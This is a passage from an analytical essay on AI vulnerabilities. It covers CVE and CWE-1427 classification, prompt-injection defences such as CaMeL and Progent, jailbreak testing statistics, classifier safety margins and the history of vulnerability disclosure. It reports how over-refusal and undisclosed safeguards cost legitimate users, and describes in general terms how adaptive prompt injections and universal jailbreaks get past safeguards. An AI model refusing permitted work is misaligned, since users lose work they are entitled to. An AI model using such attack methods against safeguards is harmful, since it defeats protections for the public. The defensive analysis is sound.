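The CVE Program's AI Working Group also holds that most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). In late 2024, the group prepared a survey to find out what in AI was "CVE-able" (CVE Board, 2024). By 1 October 2025, it had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them, to clarify when a vulnerability in an AI system should get an identifier (CVE Board, 2025). The draft's main subjects included unsafe loading of model files and prompt injection. The Board asked for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities apart from weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.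 No final version appears to be public, so numbering authorities still have to apply the general rules to AI products case by case.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established frameworks such as the CVE Program. In *No CVE, No Problem*, the security company Zafran argues that defenders find it harder to write detection rules when researchers describe the same data-poisoning method in different ways. That is a good argument for giving each attack method a shared name, but CVE only provides identifiers for flaws in particular products.

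### Weakness classes and CWE-1427

CWE, the catalogue of weaknesses, supplies shared names. A weakness class is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product. For example, CIRCL files the GitLab vulnerability under the class CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Prompt injection is what the attacker does, so CIRCL's *CWE 1427* lists the phrase as an "attack-oriented" alternative name.

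CWE-1427, reproduced in full in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directives. This places the mistake in how the product constructs the prompt, as NVIDIA would. The catalogue treats the class as a special kind of command injection, in which a program passes untrusted text to something that carries out commands. In older kinds of injection, neutralising input means removing or marking the characters that could start a command. According to the entry, however, a model often has no way to tell malicious language from legitimate language, so the remedy that the class's name suggests often doesn't exist.

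According to the entry, jailbreaking may need a different class. So may prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, which can happen in indirect prompt injection and did happen in the salary list example. Someone classifying the office assistant's vulnerability might reasonably choose CWE-1427, its parent class for command injection, or a class for excessive permissions.

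By early December 2026, CIRCL's database linked 32 vulnerabilities to CWE-1427 and nearly 29,000 to SQL injection. One of the 32 is in IBM's operating system IBM i, where a program calls a library without specifying exactly which one, so users can run their own code with administrator rights. Nothing in the description involves a language model, so the label looks like a mistake.

Another entry, from November 2026, suggests that weaknesses of this kind don't affect all models alike. Kiro Web, Amazon's online coding tool, mishandled content that mixed data with markup. If an agent repeated an attacker's text back to the user, the attacker could run commands in the user's workspace. The entry lists five models with which this could happen, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon fixed Kiro Web itself, so the identifier went to the application, but a customer's exposure depended partly on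 which model they used.

### What 295 advisories recorded

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined how well the existing classes work in practice. They searched the security advisories on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, affecting 133 software packages.

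A keyword can turn up in an advisory about something else, so they sorted the packages by hand. They classed a package as LLM-associated if it would lose its core purpose without language models. These 84 packages, including vLLM and Ollama, which run models, had 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as databases for searching text by meaning, that often support language models. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models.

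The most common weaknesses across the 295 advisories were long-known types. Code injection appeared 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialization (the mistake in Flair's model loading) appeared 22 times each. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding error specific to language models.

They then randomly selected 100 of the 260 advisories about packages with an actual or possible LLM role. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory with categories from OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications. Supply chain risks, which come from the components a product depends on, applied to 44 advisories. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more power to act than it should, applied to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than one category applied to 37 advisories.

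The CWE classes do not express how these weaknesses combine. In seven advisories, prompt injection occurred together with unsafe handling of the model's output and excessive agency. Typically, an attacker's text changes what the model sends to a tool, and the tool executes that output as a command without any software checking it. An advisory that classes this as command injection is correct about the last step but does not show that the attack passed through a model. GitHub's advisories also have no field for whether a language model is involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to sort 133 packages by hand.

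CWE-1427 could have helped, and it was in the catalogue throughout the period. But it isn't in the list of pairings of OWASP category and CWE class that occurred at least four times, so at most three of the 18 prompt injection advisories used it.

The study is good evidence about the software around models but weak evidence about the models themselves, because GitHub's advisories concern packages that people download and update. A chatbot that runs on its developer's machines would not normally appear there, however badly it behaved. None of the 100 advisories fell under misinformation, the category for invented citations, but the researchers caution that this may reflect what people report rather than an absence of the risk.

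### The case for a wider word, and its cost

All four test cases are flaws as Longpre and colleagues use the word, as long as the developer or deployer has a policy against false citations. The office assistant has a flaw, which is also a vulnerability or a hazard, from the day it goes into service. The incident occurs only when the salary list reaches the stranger.

Longpre and colleagues prefer the broad term because a person who finds a problem should not have to classify it before reporting it. Some of the reporting systems they surveyed accept only vulnerabilities, others accept only incidents, and a few accept almost anything. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw. Reporters first answer a few classifying questions, and their answers determine which details they are asked to provide.

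Those questions are necessary because the recipient learns so little from the word "flaw". A company told of a vulnerability knows that an attacker could exploit it, that the repair is urgent, and that publicity before the repair could help the attacker. None of this applies to invented citations, because no attacker is waiting to learn about them and lawyers are better off if someone warns them at once. Such a broad term also makes counts hard to interpret, since a false citation counts the same as a stolen mailbox.

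What counts as a vulnerability in a language model also depends more on whose policy applies than it does in conventional software. The schoolboy's poem is a flaw in a homework helper but may be acceptable in a tool for playwrights. Software security policies vary too, but hardly any would let strangers read a company's salary list.

It is sensible to accept reports of flaws but reserve the word "vulnerability" for those that let an attacker break a security policy. This definition covers the model file and the email but excludes the false citation and most jailbreaks. The exclusion is awkward for the worst jailbreaks. A prompt that reliably gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent does not fit the CVE Program's definition well, because it gives nobody access to a computer. But some attackers would want that prompt, and the developer has good reason to work quickly on safeguards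 and keep the prompt secret until they can stop it.

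## What it means to fix a language model

Quillbill's vendor fixed the flaw in its invoice page with a few lines of code, and the flaw will not return unless someone changes them. Before releasing the patch, the vendor could run regression tests, which repeat old checks to see whether a change has broken anything that used to work. The patch removes the vulnerability from every copy that receives it, but copies that nobody updates remain vulnerable. The fix takes some programming and the effort of installing it.

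A developer can't patch a language model this way, because no identifiable line in the weights produces the schoolboy's cruel poem or leaks the manager's salary list. The remedies are to train the model further, limit what it can do, block some of its inputs and outputs, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it.

### Further training

In further training, a developer gives the model examples of the desired behaviour and adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. The same weights also help produce answers to unrelated questions. A model that learns to refuse requests about growing a pathogen may therefore start refusing a student's questions about yeast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how responses to both kinds of request changed over four generations of models. The scores are for biology questions put to the models without classifiers around them.

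| Model | Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but wrongly refused twice as many harmless requests. GPT-5.5 reversed that increase and was almost as safe as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused even fewer harmless requests but was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5. More than refusal training changed between these models. Still, the scores suggest that training can improve both safety and the handling of harmless requests, and that a developer has to measure both every time.

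Training can also greatly reduce jailbreaks and prompt injections. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's tests of known prompt injections in search results and tool outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 out of 1, up from 0.42 for GPT-5.1.

But an attacker who fails can try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attackers who adapted their prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower actual figures suggest that some situations resist attack much better than others. Even so, a model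 that resists 95% of single attempts gives little protection against someone who can try a hundred times.

### Why prompt injection may be permanent

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that no amount of such training is likely to remove prompt injection completely. His argument runs as follows:

1. A database handles instructions and data differently. Instructions are things it does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query.
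2. A remedy can therefore enforce the difference at the root, as the parameterised query does.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.
4. Training a model to put instructions first, marking some text as data, and detecting suspicious text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully remove prompt injection, and that designers should limit its effects. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Ordinary software should therefore restrict what the model can do once an attacker has confused it. An organisation that cannot tolerate the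 remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the task.

One rule he finds attractive is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The office assistant would lose permission to send messages as soon as it opened the stranger's email. This would have protected the salary list, but it would also stop the assistant from replying to customers. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

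The first three premises are sound. The fourth doesn't prove that a model could never learn a very reliable distinction, and OpenAI's rising scores show that models are learning a better one. However, a learned distinction comes with no guarantee, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much that matters against a persistent attacker. (David C also writes that SQL injection is now rare on websites, which is hard to reconcile with its second place on MITRE's 2025 list, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

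### Separating instructions from data outside the model

The argument concerns a model that receives everything as one text. A designer who accepts the argument can still keep instructions and data apart in the software around the model. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does this with two models. David C cites it as an early example of the approach he recommends.

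As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed to carry it out. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which has no tools, and stores the answer as a value. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.

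Suppose the manager asks this kind of assistant to summarise the day's post. The first model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. The stranger's hidden line reaches only the second model. It may spoil the summary, but the salary list is not sent to anyone because the program has no step that sends anything. If the manager instead asks the assistant to send a colleague the file she requested in her email, the program does have a sending step, and an attacker might influence which file it picks. Before sending the file, the interpreter therefore uses the labels to check whether the recipient may read it.

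CaMeL is the closest thing so far to a parameterised query for language models, because it fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text with planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

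Even a perfect version would leave some problems. The second model can still produce a misleading summary, and a user may paste in hostile text that the system then treats as the user's own. CaMeL's designers also showed that information could leak indirectly through the program's behaviour. The hardest cases for Narisetty and colleagues are tasks in which untrusted text is supposed to determine the action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email's sender asks for one. CaMeL can prompt the user to approve the action, but people who approve dozens of actions a day stop reading the requests.

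Results from 2026 are mixed. Narisetty and colleagues, whose firm builds security tools of this kind, retested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. With a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. An attack they designed to get around Progent did no better than the standard one, though they tried only one such attack.

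*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a simplified imitation of CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer, and neither gave any clear protection. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. The test is weak evidence about the full CaMeL design, but it suggests that a defence that works for emails and bank transfers may not work for an agent with a command line, where one permitted tool can do almost anything.

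Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that agents that delegate work to other agents can be insecure as a group even when each one uses CaMeL. An agent's labels are lost when it passes text to the next agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted request. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The fix made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models and may shrink as models improve.

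A newer design in *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) also stopped every attack on AgentDojo, including attacks that adapted to it. That test supplied an ideal policy for every task, defining exactly what the agent should be allowed to do. In practice, a person or another model has to write those policies, and the agent's safety depends on how well they are written.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

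Limiting a model's permissions does little to stop a user who only wants text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers use classifiers for this, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block the ones that look dangerous.

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to the computation required and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts these figures at about 1% and 0.05% for the newer version. The newer version needs less computation because it works in two stages. A very simple classifier reads signals that the main model already produces internally, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic during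 a month of real use.

A classifier leaves the model's knowledge in place and blocks only what it detects. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology exchanges and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones.

A developer can catch more harmful requests by also blocking some that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". The company made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. The margin also reduces the damage from jailbreaks, since a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless answers.

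Dangerous requests are rare, which makes a wide margin expensive. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 200 of them dangerous:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 160 (80%) | 190 (95%) |
| Dangerous requests answered | 40 | 10 |
| Honest requests blocked | 500 (0.05%) | 20,000 (2%) |

The wide margin stops 30 more dangerous requests but also blocks 19,500 more honest ones, or 650 for each additional dangerous request it stops. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests are about nerve agents, but it would be absurd if they were for cruel poems.

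Safeguards made Fable 5 substantially less useful. In independent tests reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it answered 93.18% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures. At launch, Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this by saying that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85%. A better classifier can thus divert fewer questions at the same level of protection, though Anthropic says only that the new one still "generally" catches harmful content and doesn't report how much it misses.

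In June, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained the nearest equivalent to a patch, a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, whereas Quillbill's patch did not stop customers from viewing their own invoices.

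When a developer discloses a block, users at least know about it. Fable 5 also had hidden safeguards against its use in developing advanced language models. Anthropic made them visible after complaints, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

### What 198,000 attempts can show

Developers test a classifier by paying people to attack it and counting the successes, because they can't check it by repeating one request, as the researcher did with Quillbill's patch. Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend about 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but found none.

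If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if 198,000 attempts all fail, *p* is at most 3/198,000, or about 1 in 66,000, with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, an attacker who automated a million attempts would expect about 15 successes.

The testers did find one lesser jailbreak, which worked on more than five of the eight questions. With one success, the upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks is about 4.7/198,000, or 1 in 42,000. Cunningham and colleagues note that the observed rate was the lowest of the four systems they tested, but one success is too few to establish an improvement. An earlier two-stage version had five such jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. If the new system were just as weak, testers would still find one or none in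 198,000 attempts almost half the time.

The bounds also assume that attempts are independent, but the testers averaged nearly two attempts a minute, so most must have been small variations on earlier ones. If the 198,000 attempts covered only 300 separate ideas, the bound for a new idea would be 3/300, or 1%.

The bound also holds only if future attacks resemble the tests. None of the 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage system produced a jailbreak that answered all the questions in full detail, which would put the bound at about 1 in 190,000. Yet experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound applied to attacks by the people Anthropic had recruited through the programme, who were less skilled than those experts.

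In April 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards within six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, which concerned a different model and a different kind of danger. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that AISI also jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5, within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer work by agents. Skilled testers can evidently find more in a few hours than less skilled testers find in a very large number of attempts.

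OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's report, but AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. In July, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expects to find similar ones.

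OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks shows how narrow such a repair can be. With the best universal jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After further changes, it solved none. This is good evidence that the changes stopped that jailbreak, but weak evidence that they would stop a different one.

### Accounts, withdrawal and released weights

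Since some jailbreaks will work, developers also watch for people who keep trying. OpenAI reviews accounts that its monitoring flags as risky, and may restrict or ban them. It also applies stricter settings to higher-risk accounts. These measures can stop a persistent offender whose individual requests look innocent. They are less effective against someone with a new account, and they can lock out a security researcher whose work resembles an attacker's. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", and offers wider access to researchers who verify their identity.

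Withdrawal removes every flaw in a model, along with everything useful about it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

When the developer runs the model on its own machines, all these remedies reach every user at once, and customers have nothing to install. But users also receive changes they don't want. According to Fortune, programmers complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its coding tool and made it worse.

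Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. Classifiers and account checks are separate from the weights, so anyone with a copy can run the model without them. They can also train the model to stop refusing. Even with their refusals intact, open-weight models are easier to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers had broken every leading system they tried, and open-weight models about 15 times more easily than closed ones.

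This matters much more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. A recruiter who runs an open model wants protection from hidden instructions in CVs, so will gladly install a better version or put CaMeL around the model. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old version.

Any lasting protection against misuse of an open model therefore has to be in the weights before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well for models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

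Safeguards on hosted models also protect the public only temporarily, because open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Blocking a new hacking ability in a hosted model may therefore give software vendors only a few months to patch the vulnerabilities that ability could exploit.

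## How software companies and researchers agreed on disclosure

A few months' warning helps software vendors only if someone tells them what to patch. From 1988 until about 2014, researchers and software companies argued over whom the finder of a vulnerability should tell, and when. Most of them came to accept coordinated disclosure with a deadline. Now that AI models can find vulnerabilities, people are arguing again over how long that deadline should be.

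### From the Morris worm to Bugtraq

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It got in through a buffer overflow in a service called finger, through a debugging feature in mail software, and by guessing passwords. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not keep it out by making a machine falsely report a copy. Copies piled up until the machines could do little besides run them. The worm reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet, by the usual estimate.

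Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon worked out how to stop the Morris worm of November 1988, but they had trouble telling other sites because many had disconnected from the network that carried their email. That same month, the US defence research agency DARPA had Carnegie Mellon set up CERT/CC so that there would be one place to call. CERT/CC also handled vulnerability reports and published an advisory once a fix was ready.

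At first this arrangement had no deadline, so a vendor could keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Administrators complained that advisories came late and contained too little detail. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing the details openly. Its members practised full disclosure, publishing everything about a vulnerability as early as possible. They often included an exploit, a program that carries out the attack. They argued that customers cannot demand a patch for a problem they have never heard of, and that criminals may already know about it. An exploit also made it hard for a vendor to dismiss a report the way Microsoft had when it replied that SQL injection was not a problem.

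### Microsoft's objection

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed full disclosure for some of the damage done by five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He pointed out that each worm used a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some contained the published code, copied down to the file names.

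Culp also denied that publishing exploits helped defenders. He argued that an administrator needs a patch or a workaround and doesn't have to understand the attack, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publishing exploits didn't make people act, either. Vendors had released patches for these vulnerabilities as much as a year before the worms, but few users had installed them.

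The copied code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write, but weaker evidence that secrecy would have prevented them. Morris had written his worm without a published exploit, and Culp accepted that skilled attackers would keep writing worms. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch, and then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, but not instructions for the attack. Vendors called this "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. Microsoft switched to the term "coordinated disclosure" in 2010.

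### How the rules emerged

Researchers had already begun to write their own rules. In 2000 rain forest puppy, who had published the article on SQL injection, issued RFPolicy. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report, after which the researcher could publish if the vendor had not replied. A vendor that stayed in touch and gave good reasons could have more time. That October, CERT/CC began publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed.

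In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake set down the emerging customs in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under the draft, vendors would acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the problem within 30. Members of the task force, which writes technical protocols, objected that the draft was a code of conduct, so Christey and Wysopal withdrew it. International standards took another decade. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) describes how a vendor should investigate and repair a vulnerability, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) describes how it should receive reports and publish advisories, but neither sets a deadline.

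In 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows vulnerability two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly, and within weeks Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch on the way. Vendors mostly adapted. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey of AI's effects on vulnerability research, reports that by February 2022 vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 vulnerabilities that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Google's size probably helped, because vendors could not scare it with a lawsuit as they might a lone researcher.

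### Paying for reports

Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty in October 1995, covering a test version of its browser. Few companies followed. Mozilla began paying $500 for serious vulnerabilities in 2004, and from 2005 the Zero Day Initiative bought vulnerabilities from researchers and passed them to the vendors. In 2009 three prominent researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, announced at a conference that they would give vendors "no more free bugs". Google started paying for Chrome vulnerabilities the next year, and Microsoft set up bounties in 2013.

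Governments began paying outsiders to report flaws later than companies did. In the spring of 2016 the US Defense Department invited people to attack some of its public websites in a programme called Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered, and 138 of their reports qualified for payment. The programme cost about $150,000, and the hackers received roughly half of that.

A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a vulnerability to the vendor instead of selling it to a criminal. It also gives the vendor some control over publication, because many programmes pay only for reports that the researcher keeps confidential. In Chrome and Firefox, outside hunters have found different kinds of vulnerability from the companies' own teams, so hiring more staff might not uncover the same flaws. But hunters lose interest in a programme over time. In 35 public programmes on the bounty platform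 HackerOne, the chance of finding another vulnerability fell faster than the rewards rose, so hunters could expect to earn more by moving to newly opened programmes.

Bounties also attract people who send whatever a language model produces. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, cancelled its bounty. Only about 5% of the reports it received in 2025 described real vulnerabilities, according to Lbath and colleagues.

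### Whether deadlines hurry vendors

The argument for publishing after a deadline, even without a patch, has three premises:

1. Vendors put off repairs when nobody presses them.
2. Someone else may find the same vulnerability in the meantime, so secrecy does not keep users safe.
3. Users who hear about a vulnerability can protect themselves.

The first premise fits the incentives of Quillbill's vendor, which bore few of its customers' losses. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long a vendor may keep a vulnerability secret. In the model, a vendor left to itself usually releases the patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period.

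Evidence from real vendors is mixed. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) estimated that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reexamined their data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public vulnerabilities stayed unpatched longer than private ones, possibly because people report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately and vendors fix those first.

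The blog reported that, after adjusting for severity and other factors, patches for private reports took 35% longer, or 63% in a later version. Its printed results seem to show the opposite. In this kind of statistical model, a positive coefficient means the patch comes sooner, and the average effect for private reports is positive. If the blog has labelled its variable correctly, its adjusted figures agree with the raw ones, and the re-analysis does not support deadlines.

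The Zero Day Initiative's records also suggest that vendors work to disclosure deadlines. The initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But there was no comparison group with a different deadline, and the medians exclude vulnerabilities that were never fixed.

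### How often two people find the same vulnerability

Rescorla, whose paper first appeared in 2004, doubted that finders should report vulnerabilities even to the vendor. He assumed that a report leads to a patch and an advisory, and that criminals then attack everyone who has not installed the patch. Call the cost of these attacks *C*_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, criminals discover the vulnerability for themselves with probability *p*. They exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of *C*_priv, until the public finds out and the same wave of attacks follows. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

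*p* × (*C*_priv + *C*_pub) > *C*_pub.

If the public attacks would cost $1 million and the secret ones $200,000, *p* has to be above 83%.

If the supply of vulnerabilities is practically inexhaustible, *p* is close to zero. Rescorla also worked out the most favourable case for disclosure that his data allowed, in which criminals eventually find every vulnerability but take years to do so. Most people would rather suffer a harm later than now, so future harm is discounted. Even at a discount rate of only 3% a year, secret exploitation would have to make a criminal's discovery about 12% more harmful than a researcher's before reporting was worthwhile. He thought that unlikely, partly because such secrets reportedly leaked within about a month.

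The calculation depends on people finding vulnerabilities in random order. If everyone tends to find the same ones first, someone else will soon find a vulnerability that one person keeps quiet about. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that in his experience others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In 2017, two groups published measurements of how often different people find the same vulnerability. One group, at RAND, obtained vulnerabilities that exploit developers had kept secret and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. Over the full 14 years of data, the share was 40%, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The security firm Flashpoint thought the annual figure was far too low and complained that nobody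 could check it because the data were closed.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, instead counted duplicate reports among 2,649 vulnerabilities. They found that 10.1% had been discovered more than once, though the rate was 2.4% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 6.2% for Chrome, 17.1% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These rates can't be compared directly with RAND's figure because they aren't annual and they cover vulnerabilities that people reported.

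At RAND's rate, the chance that an outsider finds a given vulnerability during a 90-day wait is only about 1.4%. So before people used AI models to look for vulnerabilities, the risk of rediscovery was a modest reason to hurry, and the main reason for deadlines was to press vendors to fix their software.

### What users do with the news

News of a vulnerability helps users most when it comes with a patch, but even then they are slow to install it. In large organisations, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to Lbath and colleagues. They also cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half the machines and manual updates took 41. Culp was right that most users don't respond to warnings, and automatic updates have done more to get patches installed than publicity could.

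Attackers also respond to disclosure. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) repeats Rescorla's worry that a patch may draw attention to a vulnerability that no attacker would otherwise have found. Earlier research that Rescorla cites found relatively few break-ins when only a description was public, and many more once someone released a tool to exploit the vulnerability. That supports a compromise many researchers now follow, which is to announce the vulnerability with the patch but withhold the technical details for some weeks.

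Without a patch, users can do little except switch off the vulnerable feature or take the whole system offline, which is expensive. A small shop with an invoicing program is unlikely to do either. The third premise is therefore the weakest. A deadline protects users mainly by getting the vendor to finish the patch in time.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced a policy for reporting vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. OpenAI expected such reports to become routine as AI grew more capable. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the usual 90-day disclosure period to 30 days for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and to 45 days for all others. The change applies to reports made from 1 January 2027.

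If a maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. The limit for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using stays at seven days. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable where a quick fix is impossible, for example in critical infrastructure or when the flaw is in a technical standard. The new policy leaves out AI findings that no human has reviewed.

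Anthropic's reason is that two assumptions behind the old disclosure period no longer hold: that people write fixes at human speed, and that two researchers are unlikely to find the same bug. Models now help programmers repair software, and when one model turns up a bug, there is a growing chance that someone using a different model will too.

The point about rediscovery is persuasive. When many people run a few similar models on the same code, their searches should overlap much more than those of researchers who each follow their own interests, so Rescorla's assumption of random order looks doubtful. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure, and the right deadline depends heavily on that figure. If the risk is the same every day:

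| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's figure) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% | 17% |

At RAND's rate, the shorter period would barely change the chance that someone else finds the vulnerability while users are waiting. At a rate of 90%, it would cut that chance by 26 percentage points.

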